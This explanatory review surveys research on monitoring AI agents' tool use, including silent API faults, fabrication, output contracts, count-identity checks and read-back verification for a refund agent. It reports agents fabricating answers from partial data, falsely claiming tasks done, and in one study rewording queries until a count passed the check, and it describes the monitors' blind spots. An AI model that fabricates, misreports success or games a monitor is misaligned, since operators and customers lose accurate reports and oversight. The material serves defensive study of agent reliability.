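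Half of the classifier's flags were correct at that setting. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would find about seven of the shop's ten wrong refunds a day and also flag more than 100 correct refunds. This estimate assumes that the shop's failures show up in the wording, but a stuck refund wouldn't.

### When the agent accepts incomplete data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested whether agents notice bad data themselves. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server, and made one chosen tool call in each task go wrong. The nine faults included timeouts, missing files, locked databases, refused access and partial data that arrived without an error.

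The researchers, who knew the correct answers, sorted 2,100 runs into three groups. The agent was correct in 45.6% of runs, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%, meaning it stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission and 13.2% when it required a login. The figure for partial data is probably too low because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the result had only one row to begin with.

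Kaynar and colleagues ran a second experiment that changed only what the faulty call returned, to separate the effect of the data from that of the task. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned a clear denial. This fits Ye and Dang's view that a plausible wrong result is more dangerous than an empty one.

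In the mechanism that Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion, the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. In 91% of the runs where partial or malformed data occurred, the agent repeated the call at most once.

The paper also reports that agents fabricated less after retrying a failed call three or more times (7.0%) than after retrying it once or not at all (20.7%). The simpler explanation is that agents fabricate less when the error is visible, so the difference doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication. Partial data looks like a success, which gives agents no reason to retry, so those runs fall into the low-retry group. When the fault was a denial, fabrication was low regardless of the number of retries.

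It's hard to say how much of this is poor judgement, because a shortened table may contain no sign that rows are missing. But when the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning before each action, fabrication on partial data rose from 38% to 52%, so the agents must sometimes have had enough information to notice that data was missing.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that compares the agent's answer with the tools' outputs. Ordinary code checks whether the main values in the answer appear in those outputs and recalculates totals and averages. A language model reviews the agent's steps after an error and checks whether the answer addresses the question. If the monitor flags an answer, the agent can revise it once.

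The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An early version, which only asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. Checking specific values against the outputs seems much more reliable than asking a model that question.

On partial data, however, fabrication fell only to 32.1%. The monitor starts reviewing the agent's steps after a visible error, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Recalculating the total doesn't help either, because $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received.

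Judges also disagreed about how agents had failed. Two models sorted 216 runs into categories such as getting stuck in retries or drifting from the goal. They agreed on 67% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the same models compared each final answer with the correct one, they agreed on 94% and kappa rose to 0.91. That question was easier, and the models had an answer key, which the shop doesn't have for its refunds.

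### Making the agent check before it claims

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested whether agents make fewer false claims if they have to look at evidence first. Four models wrote code for mechanical parts, such as a plate with four holes, and geometry software measured the results. Each model attempted 13 tasks three times, for a total of 156 attempts per setup.

| Setup | Claims of "done" | Claim precision | Silent failures |
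|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt without measurements | 153 | 64.1% | 22 |
| Agent must see measurements of its final part | 126 | 96.0% | 5 |
| Separate planner, coder and checker | 89 | 95.5% | 4 |

Claim precision is the share of "done" claims that are true. In single attempts, 55 of the 153 claims were false. In 33 of those, the code didn't produce a valid part, which a basic test would catch. The other 22 attempts produced parts that looked complete but failed at least one check, a kind of false success that the authors call silent failure. The planner, coder and checker setup achieved its high precision partly by making fewer claims, and it did not approve 11 correct parts.

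Requiring verification also gave the agent measurements and further attempts. To separate these effects, Rodrigues and colleagues ran another 156 attempts with the same measurements but let the agent claim success before seeing the results for its latest part. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and claim precision fell to 67.6%. This suggests that measurements do little good unless the harness makes the agent wait for them.

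That comparison is confounded because two of the four models ran the looser version three months later, one of them through a different service. The difference between 14 and 5 could also be chance (p = 0.056), though the difference in claim precision is much too large to be chance.

One task specification, for an L-shaped bracket, had two reasonable readings and accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the table. Without it, the counts were 16, 2 and 0 out of 144, so verification still had an advantage. The only expert who reviewed the grading was a co-author. The rates come from a small set of parts and wouldn't carry over to refunds.

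Verification still depends on the agent acting on what it sees. One agent received measurements showing that a hole was 15 mm deep instead of 30 mm. It noted in its reply that the hole was half the required length, then claimed with 60% confidence that it was done.

### Would a stronger model or a better prompt solve the problem?

Better models make fewer of these errors. When models had a single attempt at each mechanical part, 31% of the valid parts that Claude Haiku 4.5 called done were wrong, compared with 10% for the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the experiment with faulty tools, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9%. Many of the judges that did badly were small or are now old, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

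But the improvement is uneven. DeepSeek-V4 still fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data. Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 overall but fabricated more than three times as often. On tau2-bench, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. Advani found that Qwen tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

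Prompts help when they direct a model to evidence it already has. When Mohammadi showed a judge every step but asked only about the reply, Δ was 0.69 for faults that left the reply unchanged. Asking the judge to check each step raised Δ to 1.00. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never invent values, which lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. Most of that drop came from faults with an error message. On partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, presumably because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

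In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used labelled runs to improve a judge's instructions automatically. The share of failed customer service runs that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. But that was a difference of only three runs, and the judge's overall agreement with the correct labels didn't improve significantly.

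Letting a judge gather evidence with tools may help more than rewriting its prompt. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 agent runs involving web searches, databases and office software. It scored the judges by F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale up to 100. When judges could use tools instead of only reading transcripts, F1 rose from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini.

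Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any tools, so a stronger model can make up for much of the missing access when the transcript contains enough clues. At the shop, such a model might catch a refund for order 1128 when the customer had written 1182, since both numbers are in the transcript. It would need information from outside the conversation to find the stuck refund.

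## What can a monitor learn from the response?

The harness receives every response before the agent does, so it can test the response with ordinary code. It can check whether the data are plausible, for instance whether a refund amount is positive. It can also send the server more queries and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. These checks work best on reads, but they matter for refunds too, since a wrong read can lead to a wrong refund.

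### Checking the form of the data

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is part of a standard for connecting language models to outside software. It lets a tool's developer publish an output schema, which lists the fields in the tool's results and the type of each one. The server must return results that match the schema, and the program that receives them should check that they do. But output schemas are optional, so a harness may have no schema to check a tool's results against.

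Servers can also violate their own schemas. *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes a tool in Apple's programming software that declared an output schema but returned no structured data. Checking the response against the declared schema would catch this on the first call.

Data can match a schema and still be wrong. Suppose the schema for the shop's refund tool requires a number called "amount". A result without an amount fails the check, but −25 and 2,500 both pass because they are numbers. *SATORI* (Alonso, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from the business directory Yelp, whose schema only requires latitude to be a number. A latitude of 200 would pass, even though the maximum is 90.

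A developer can write stricter requirements by hand, such as "the amount must be positive". These are called contracts, a term for any property that a tool's result should satisfy. Writing contracts for every field of every tool takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to generate them automatically. Alonso and colleagues had a language model read each field's name and description and suggest contracts. On 17 operations from 12 commercial APIs, the suggestions had an F1 score of 74.3%, compared with 69.3% for AGORA+, an older program that learns contracts from recorded responses. Together, the two methods found 90% of the contracts the researchers listed as correct, so the documentation and the recordings each contain information that the other lacks.

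### Learning contracts from correct runs

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) learn contracts from recordings of agents using tools that work properly. For each tool, their program looks for six kinds of regularity. The examples in the table are invented for the shop.

| Kind of contract | When the program accepts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and types | The field appears in every recorded result, with these types | "amount" is always there and is a number |
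| Echoed arguments | At least two calls, and the result repeats the request's value every time | The order number in the response is the one in the request |
| Positive values | At least three results, all above zero | The refund is more than $0 |
| Categories | The field's name suggests a category, with at least four results and at most eight different values | The status is "pending", "settled" or "failed" |
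| Linear relations | At least four results, with three or more different values, fit one straight line | The refund is the item's price plus $5 postage |
| Date order | At least two results, with two dates always in the same order | The order date is not after the delivery date |

A single exception in the recordings is enough to reject a contract. The program learned contracts from 400 recorded tasks in less than two seconds, without calling a language model.

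The program requires very few examples to infer a contract, so some contracts may hold only by coincidence. If the shop's recordings come from a week in which every customer returned a whole order, the program may learn that the refund always equals the order total, and then flag the first partial refund. *MASTOR* (2026) likewise notes that AGORA+'s contracts depend on how varied the recorded calls are. Alonso and colleagues add that faulty responses in the recordings can produce wrong contracts. The shop would therefore need to know that its recorded refunds were correct, but checking refunds is what it wanted the contracts for.

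### How many faults the contracts catch

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their contracts on the harder tasks in ToolMaze, a benchmark of simulated multi-step tasks in which some tools are designed to return bad data. They never tested a contract on a task it had learned from. The contracts flagged 79.6% of the faulty results and 1.39% of the correct ones. An early version that used only schemas flagged 55% of the faulty results and 18% of the correct ones, so learning from recordings seems to help most by reducing false alarms.

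ToolMaze's faults may have been especially easy for the detector to catch, because they include values with the wrong type or an impossible sign, which the contracts check for. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore ran a second test with eight types of fault taken from Wu's descriptions of incidents in a working agent system. Whoever wrote the faults had read those descriptions but had not seen the kinds of contract the detector used.

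Recall fell to about 46%. The detector caught 25 of 30 faults (83%) that showed up in structured values, such as a value in the wrong field, but only 6 of 27 (22%) that were hidden in plausible text. It also missed all eight cases in which the data had been cut short, the kind of fault that most often led Kaynar and colleagues' agents to make up answers. The numbers are small, and the researchers still planted the faults themselves, so 46% is a rough guide to its recall on unfamiliar faults rather than a rate for real systems.

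They also ran the detector on real responses that other researchers had recorded from 427 public tools. It flagged 0.80% of the responses it had not learned from. Some flags were correct. For example, one was for a flight information service that had returned an "invalid ident" error inside a response marked as successful. Nobody checked every flag, so 0.80% isn't a false-alarm rate. All the flags came from 54 of the tools, which suggests the number of alarms at the shop would depend heavily on which APIs it uses.

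### How many alarms the shop would get

If the ToolMaze rates applied to the shop's 2,000 daily refunds, with one response checked per refund, the detector would catch 79.6% of the 10 wrong refunds, or about 8. It would also flag 1.39% of the 1,990 correct ones, or about 28. Staff would get about 36 alarms a day, of which 22% would be real.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are wrong, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

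share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

At the shop, p is 0.005. The next table keeps f at 1.39% and changes only the recall.

| Recall | Wrong refunds caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.6% (ToolMaze faults) | 8.0 | 27.7 | 22% |
| 46% (faults based on incidents) | 4.6 | 27.7 | 14% |
| 22% (faults inside plausible text) | 2.2 | 27.7 | 7% |

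Thirty-six alarms a day may be manageable, since a person could check each one in a few minutes. But for half of the alarms to be real at the highest recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4%.

The estimate of 28 false alarms is probably too low, because the 1.39% rate applies to each tool result and an agent usually makes several calls before it issues a refund. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's runs without faults, 14 of 114 (12%) contained at least one false alarm. Refunds probably take fewer steps than ToolMaze tasks, so the shop's rate per refund should fall between 1.39% and 12%.

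The estimate of eight caught refunds is much more doubtful, because it assumes that every wrong refund leaves a trace in the response. A stuck refund can pass all six kinds of check. A refund on order 1128 instead of 1182 can also pass them, because the response repeats the order number the agent sent. Recall for errors like these could be close to zero.

### Why a list of other tools helped

When Panthi and Abdelfattah's program detects a fault, it lets the agent decide what to do. It passes on the suspicious result with a warning that names the broken contract and lists tools the agent could try next.

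The warnings helped on ToolMaze. Four models attempted the same 80 faulty tasks with and without them, and completed tasks rose from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 of 320 (28.1%). In 62 cases a model succeeded only with the warnings, and in 7 it succeeded only without them. A fifth model, tested separately, completed 5 of its 80 tasks without the warnings and 20 with them.

Agents did about as well with a general warning that the result might be unreliable (43 of 114 runs) as with a diagnosis of what was wrong with the data (40 of 114). This suggests that the warning's effect didn't depend on the diagnosis.

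They then removed the list of tools instead. When agents got the general warning, it appeared on every tool result, faulty or not. Agents completed 29 of 114 runs without any warning, 30 with the warning alone and 43 with the warning and the list. An agent that learns only that a weather report is wrong still has to find another weather service, and none of the 270 tool descriptions mentioned which tools could replace each other. Agents could get that information only from the list.

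The diagnosis may still have an effect smaller than about 18 percentage points, which the experiment could not reliably detect. The evidence that the list helps is modest (p = 0.028), and most of the improvement came from one of the two models.

The gain may not carry over to the shop, which probably has only one payment system. The list always included the tool that had just returned the bad result, so one option was to call that tool again. Repeating the call is harmless for a weather report, but a second refund request may pay the customer twice.

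Warnings also did little when agents could finish the task despite the fault. On simulated retail tasks where the payment didn't match the item total, one model completed 35 of 50 with or without warnings, but when an order had an impossible status, warnings raised its completions from 6 to 20 out of 50. Warnings didn't change the completion rate on faults based on real incidents either, where agents finished about two thirds of the tasks without them.

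But bad data can do harm even when the agent finishes the task. In the incident tests without warnings, the researchers could trace the planted value in 122 runs. It reached a later tool call or the final answer in 27 of them, and 17 of those 27 still passed the benchmark's test.

### Checking an answer with more queries

Learned contracts are little help in catching a wrong number that is plausible. If the agent asks how many of Monday's orders have been refunded, a contract that checks for a positive whole number would accept both 40 and 120. Software testers have an older method for this problem, metamorphic testing. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) describes it in three steps: make a call, make a second call with a deliberate change, and check whether the two results are related in the way they should be. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer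 to either call. Ye and Dang's three-call probe is a method of this type.

Testers normally use it before they release software. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi put it in the harness, where it runs while the agent works. Their program, SilentGuard, checks counts with the following identity:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

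Suppose 120 orders were placed on Monday (condition A) and 40 of them have the status "refund" (condition B). The other 80 must have a different status, so the record counts the server reports for "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to the 120 it reports for "A". The agent only sends the "A and B" query, and the harness sends the other two.

| What the server does | A and B | A and not B | Sum | Result |
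|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies both conditions | 40 | 80 | 120 | Passes |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 240 | Fails |
| Counts five extra orders as B | 45 | 75 | 120 | Passes, but 45 is wrong |
| Ignores the word "not" | 40 | 40 | 80 | Fails, but 40 is right |

In the second row, the server ignores the status, so it returns all of Monday's orders for both queries. The sum is twice what it should be, and the check catches the fault.

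The third row shows a fault that the check can't catch. The server might compare only the beginning of the status, so "refund" also matches five orders marked "refund_rejected". It would then count those five under B and leave them out of "not B". The two counts would be wrong but consistent with each other, so their sum would still be 120.

The check must also cover every condition, including A. Suppose the shop has 400 orders, 150 of them refunded, and the server ignores the date condition, A. The harness gets 150 for "A and B", 250 for "A and not B" and 400 for "A". The first two counts add up to the third, so the test passes although the right answer was 40. If the harness negates A instead, it gets 150 for "A and B", 150 for "not A and B" and 150 for "B". The first two counts now add up to 300 instead of 150, so the test fails. SilentGuard therefore repeats the test for each condition,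 which takes two extra queries per condition.

Missing data can cause false alarms. If ten of Monday's orders have no status, many databases will leave them out of both "refund" and "not refund", and the sum will be 110. *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) describes a database testing method that adds a third query for the missing values. SilentGuard doesn't add one, so it assumes every record either meets a condition or doesn't. Totals that change between queries can also break the identity. The identity held for all 25 queries that Dip and colleagues tried on live services, but that is a small sample.

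SilentGuard has similar checks for other reads. For a list, it tests whether every record meets the filter, whether any record appears twice and whether the length matches the reported total. For a single filter, it can change the value and see whether the count changes. If an API publishes the parameters it accepts, SilentGuard rejects requests that use any others.

### How common these faults are in public APIs

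Dip and colleagues looked for silent faults in 15 public research APIs, most of them scientific databases. They sent each one a query without a filter, the same query with the correct filter, and versions with two or three plausible mistakes in the filter's name.

Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one of the wrong filter names and returned the unfiltered total with HTTP 200. The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of molecules used in drug research, which reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Three APIs also ignored a valid filter if its value contained a mistake, such as a badly written date. Counting the six that cut long lists short, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault.

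The researchers chose the mistakes, so the survey shows that these APIs can fail silently but not how often agents trigger these failures. The check that changes a filter's value caught 26 of the 28 wrong names that the servers ignored.

The survey defines failure more narrowly than Ye and Dang's study. Five of the APIs searched for a mistyped value exactly as written and usually found nothing. Dip and colleagues count this as correct behaviour, while Ye and Dang count such results as silent failures, as with "vice_president". Using Ye and Dang's definition would not change the total of 11, since all five APIs had other faults. However, the count identity would not detect this error. If the shop's agent searches Monday's orders for "refunded" instead of "settled", the count is 0 and the opposite search returns 120, so the two counts still add up to the correct total.

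### What to do when a check fails

The harness can warn the agent about a bad count or withhold it. Dip and colleagues compared these options on 36 tasks that asked how many of 400 made-up records met two or three conditions. The server returned only counts, so agents couldn't inspect the records. The researchers planted six types of fault, each repeated on every call, and ran each task twice with each fault.

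Without protection, seven openly available models gave a wrong number in 74.0% of the faulty runs. Learned contracts of the kind Panthi and Abdelfattah use lowered this only to 72.2%. The contracts fired in only 3.5% of the faulty runs because most of the wrong counts looked normal.

A warning from the count check also helped very little, with 70.1% of answers still wrong. That share fell to 18.2% when the prompt also allowed agents to answer "cannot be determined", and to 1.7% when SilentGuard withheld the number. The table gives the share of wrong answers under faults, including for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

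| Model | No protection | Warning | Warning and permission not to answer | Number withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

The agents sometimes gave wrong answers even when they had noticed the warning. With an earlier version of the check, their reported confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They seem to have thought they had to give a number. But without the check, permission not to answer had no effect. When a prompt warned of silent errors and allowed "cannot be determined", 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

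An experiment with a judge separated the effect of detecting the fault from the effect of blocking the result. It varied whether the judge saw the results of the extra queries, and whether the harness passed on the judge's assessment as advice or blocked the results the judge rated unreliable.

| | Advice to the agent | Result blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the extra queries | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
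| Judge sees the extra queries | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

Blocking didn't help when the judge had no evidence, nor did evidence that the agent could ignore. Agents reported the suspicious count in 77.4% of the runs where the better-informed judge had flagged it.

The wording of a warning may matter more than these results suggest. When the warning also named other tools the agent could use, 37.2% of answers were wrong, compared with 70.1% when it didn't. This fits Panthi and Abdelfattah's finding that agents respond better when a warning gives them something to do. Here, though, the agents mostly stopped answering and did not find the right count more often.

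GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the three GPT-5.6 models on fault-free tasks, at 98.6%, and the most likely to report a wrong count when the server was faulty. But it responded much better to warnings. A team that used only Sol might conclude that a warning and permission not to answer were enough, and then get very different results after switching to Luna.

The three models could also run the check themselves when the prompt told them to. Their wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues suggest that the models mostly refused to answer. They can't confirm this because the GPT-5.6 tests on these tasks ran on an internal platform at the biotechnology company Genentech, where all three researchers work or have worked, and company policy doesn't allow them to release the logs. Outsiders can't check those results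 either.

### The price of withholding

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by reducing how often agents give an answer at all. Under faults, the open models said in 95.8% of runs that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The low error rate is also partly a result of the design, because if an agent reports a number that hasn't passed the check, SilentGuard rejects it twice and then answers "cannot be determined" itself.

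Most of the lost correct answers probably come from the fault in which the server ignores "not". This fault breaks the harness's own queries but usually leaves the agent's original count intact, and unprotected agents gave wrong answers in only 6.2% of those runs. SilentGuard can't identify which queries returned wrong results, so it withholds the count even when it is correct.

On fault-free tasks, the open models were right 84.9% of the time with or without SilentGuard, so its drawbacks depend on how common faults are. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents without SilentGuard would answer 90% of them and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong. That seems worthwhile when a wrong answer leads to a payment. If the shop's agent can't tell whether it has already refunded an order, it can pass the case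 to a member of staff.

Hiding a bad count from agents works better than leaving it visible and refusing to accept it. When agents could still see the rejected count, 8.8% of their answers were wrong, and for one model 24.8% were. Many agents kept changing the query until a different count passed the check, and then reported it.

### New faults and automatic repair

The count check was well suited to catch several of the six planted faults, so the researchers wrote six more after finishing the program and tested the harness on 216 tasks without a language model. They also tested automatic repair, in which the harness tries to work out the correct count another way.

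| Response to a failed check | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| Withhold the count | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Repair the count automatically | 102 | 79 | 35 |

Withholding reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much weaker result than before. All 53 remaining errors were consistent with the identity. For example, one server treated different forms of a word as the same word, and the check did not detect this. Of the 122 withheld counts, 43 (about a third) were correct.

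Automatic repair raised correct answers to 57.3% on the original faults and left only 3.0% wrong. But on the new faults, 47.2% of its answers were wrong, including 49 counts it had marked as verified. In one case, when part of the database failed to respond, repair increased the number of wrong counts from 20 to 34 out of 36 tasks.

Repair fails in this way because the new route leads back to the same faulty server. Two answers may agree only because the server made the same mistake twice. The researchers also built a server that gave consistent wrong counts, and the full check caught only 2.8% of them. Catching the rest would require a source of information that doesn't depend on that server.

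### Simple checks on live services

Results on real services were better, mostly because of a much simpler check. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. The open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs without SilentGuard and 21.3% with it, while correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. For the GPT-5.6 models, wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%.

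Checking the filter's name against the API's published list of parameters did just as well by itself, with 21.0% of answers wrong. The check replaced a plausible number with an error that identified the problem, so the agent could correct the request. However, the list has to be complete, and it covers only names. When the documentation gave the right name but the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with this check alone. SilentGuard's test, which changes the filter's value, reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

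Another simple method is to send every request twice and use the second response. On ToolMaze faults that affected only the first call, agents completed 60.4% of tasks this way, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. The method barely helped when faults persisted. It also caused 2.36 repeated bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard, so the shop could use it for lookups but not for refunds.

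SilentGuard's extra queries roughly doubled the time per faulty run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, though a judge took 47.2 seconds. The method also works only for questions that the server can answer in more than one way. Dip and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that all 43 search and list operations allowed at least one exact check of the response, but none of the five write operations did. At the shop, SilentGuard could check the results of the agent's search for earlier refunds, but not whether the payment system carried out the new one.

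## How can a monitor check what an action changed?

The harness has to read the payment records to find out whether a refund went through. This separate read after a write is called a read-back check. It tests a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the records if the refund worked.

### Checking one refund

Suppose a customer returns a $40 lamp from order 1182. The harness saves a copy of the order's refund records and sends the refund request. It then reads the records again and compares them with the saved copy.

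| Test | A fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Order 1182 has a new refund | The payment system returned HTTP 200 but never made the refund |
| It has only one new refund | The reply got lost and the agent paid twice |
| The new refund is for $40 | The payment system refunded only part of the amount |
| The money went to the card that paid for the lamp | Another customer received it |
| Nothing else changed | The refund also cancelled the rest of the order |

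The monitor needs a copy of the order from before the refund because the order may already include one. If a customer bought two $40 lamps and returned one last week, the order shows a $40 refund whether or not today's refund for the second lamp went through. A test that checks only the final state for a $40 refund passes in both cases. Comparing the copies from before and after shows whether the number of refunds rose from one to two.

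Mansoor and colleagues write the postcondition as a function C(S′), which equals 1 if the final state S′ contains every effect the action should have, and 0 otherwise. This works for an invoice record. For a refund, the correct number of refunds in the final state depends on how many there were before, so the function must also take the earlier state S as an input, becoming C(S, S′).

### Checking that nothing else changed

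The last test in the table is the frame condition, which requires everything outside the intended effect to stay the same. It's the hardest of the five because an unwanted change could be anywhere, while the other tests look at one known record. The tool's response is little help in finding such a change. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) warns a model tracking an agent's changes that a tool may return only "success" even when the call has side effects on other fields.

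The automatic tests that come with benchmarks can also miss unrequested changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examined both benchmarks' tests by adding an unrequested change to runs that had otherwise done the work. In one task, repeating the last write created a fourth request and an extra notification, and the tests still passed. This wasn't typical, since in 11 of the 16 task templates a repeat added no write that the study counted, and the tests for three others rejected it.

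Extra form entries were harder to catch. A check that ran once, after the form was submitted, passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an unrequested field. Running the check after every entry caught many of these errors, but it missed extra text in the last field.

It is less clear how often agents make unrequested changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) counted writes during tasks that only required looking up information, where any write is unwanted. An agent that used a command line made unwanted writes in 9 of 465 tasks, and an agent with a fixed set of tools did so in 2 of 466. The counts come from logged requests and responses, so they omit any changes those requests triggered elsewhere in the system.

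A benchmark can compare the whole database before and after a run because nobody else is using the database. This wouldn't work for the shop, which handles 2,000 refunds a day, or one every 43 seconds on average. Two copies of its database taken a minute apart would usually differ because of unrelated changes. The harness could compare only the records that this refund might affect, such as the order, the customer's account and the stock of lamps, but it would then miss a change to another customer's order. If the database logs which program made each change, the harness can instead list every change the agent's account made while the agent handled order 1182.

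### How often valid calls leave the wrong state

In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a guest asks a travel agent program for a quiet hotel room. The program looks up the booking and tells the guest it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. ThinkingBox, a test environment, catches this by inspecting the records.

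Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used it to test agents on 507 simulated business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Every attempt starts from the same records, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions. When the conversation ends, a program extracts what changed and runs a set of checks, each of which scores 0 or 1. The verdict is their product:

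V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

A run fails if any check fails, whether an effect is missing, wrong or extra. The agent can reach the right state through any sequence of calls. Thirty of the tasks also have checks on the wording of the final reply.

Each model attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 completed the most runs, 66.5%, but succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 47.5% of the tasks. Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by their main cause. On average across 14 models, 10.3% of failures were wrong state updates, in which a write succeeded but left the records in the wrong state, for example because the agent changed the wrong record. In another 2.9%, the agent looked things up but never attempted the write. Microsoft's post, which covers an overlapping set of 12 models, reports shares of 12.1% and 2.5%.

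Multiplying each model's failure rate by its share of wrong updates gives a figure that is easier to apply:

| Model | Failed runs | Failures due to a wrong update | Wrong updates among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| o3-pro | 80.7% | 27.8% | 22.4% |

The strongest models rarely fail this way, but the last column probably understates the problem because each failed run is counted under only one main cause. About 80% went into a category for tool errors and unsuccessful lookups that the agent didn't recover from. Some of those agents carried on as if the failed call had worked, and a valid write later in the run could also have left the wrong state.

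### Where and when to read

A read-back check is only as reliable as the record it reads. The shop has an order database, and the payment company has a ledger. If the harness marks an order "refunded" whenever it receives HTTP 200, reading the order database confirms only that the harness marked the order. The check should read the ledger, because it shows whether the refund was actually made.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested agents on tasks where the response to an action could report success when the action had failed, or failure when it had worked. Adding a postcondition check reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on the study's pooled score (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38, 144 matched pairs). A GPT model gained nothing because it already avoided the incorrect claims by reporting more cautiously. An agent that says it can't confirm a refund is more honest than one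 that falsely reports success, but someone still has to check the ledger to find out whether the customer has the money.

A new refund may take a while to appear in a ledger, so Mansoor and colleagues give their verifier three possible verdicts: true, false and unknown. If refunds usually appear within a minute, a refund that is missing after five seconds should produce "unknown". If it is still missing after an hour, "false" is much more reasonable. A deletion on Railway can stay pending for 48 hours, so its verdict might have to remain "unknown" that long.

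When a check on a refund returns "unknown", the harness should wait and read again, which is safe because a read changes nothing. Treating "unknown" as true would hide stuck refunds, and treating it as false could lead the agent to pay twice. If the result is still "unknown" at a set deadline, the harness should pass the case to a member of staff. A shorter deadline reveals stuck refunds sooner but sends staff more refunds that would have arrived anyway.

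### Retrying without paying twice

Sometimes the refund really is missing and the harness has to send the request again. It can do this safely if it reuses the original request's unique key, called an idempotency key, and the payment system won't pay twice for the same key. This also prevents a double refund if the first one was only slow and comes through just after the check.

Mansoor and colleagues build the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the details of the request and a time window:

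k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash function always turns the same inputs into the same short string. The time window lets the agent make an identical request on another day, but it creates two problems for refunds. If the model itself repeats the call after the window ends, the new key is different and the customer may be paid twice. If a customer returns two identical lamps within one window, both requests could get the same key, and the customer would get only one refund. Using each return's reference number as the key would avoid both problems.

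Their full method is a piece of code that wraps each tool call:

1. Send the request with its key.
2. If the response reports success, return success.
3. If it reports a definite failure, return failure.
4. If the result is ambiguous, as after a timeout, wait and run the verifier. On "true", return success. On "false", send the request again with the same key. On "unknown", go round again.
5. When the permitted attempts run out, return failure.

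The second step leaves a serious gap for the shop because the verifier runs only after an ambiguous response, so a refund that returns HTTP 200 but then gets stuck is never checked. Yet the paper's own design principles include verifying the effect independently of the response. The shop would need to run the verifier after every success response too. The last step is also risky because it returns "failure" even when the final verdict was "unknown", and an agent told that a refund failed may try again.

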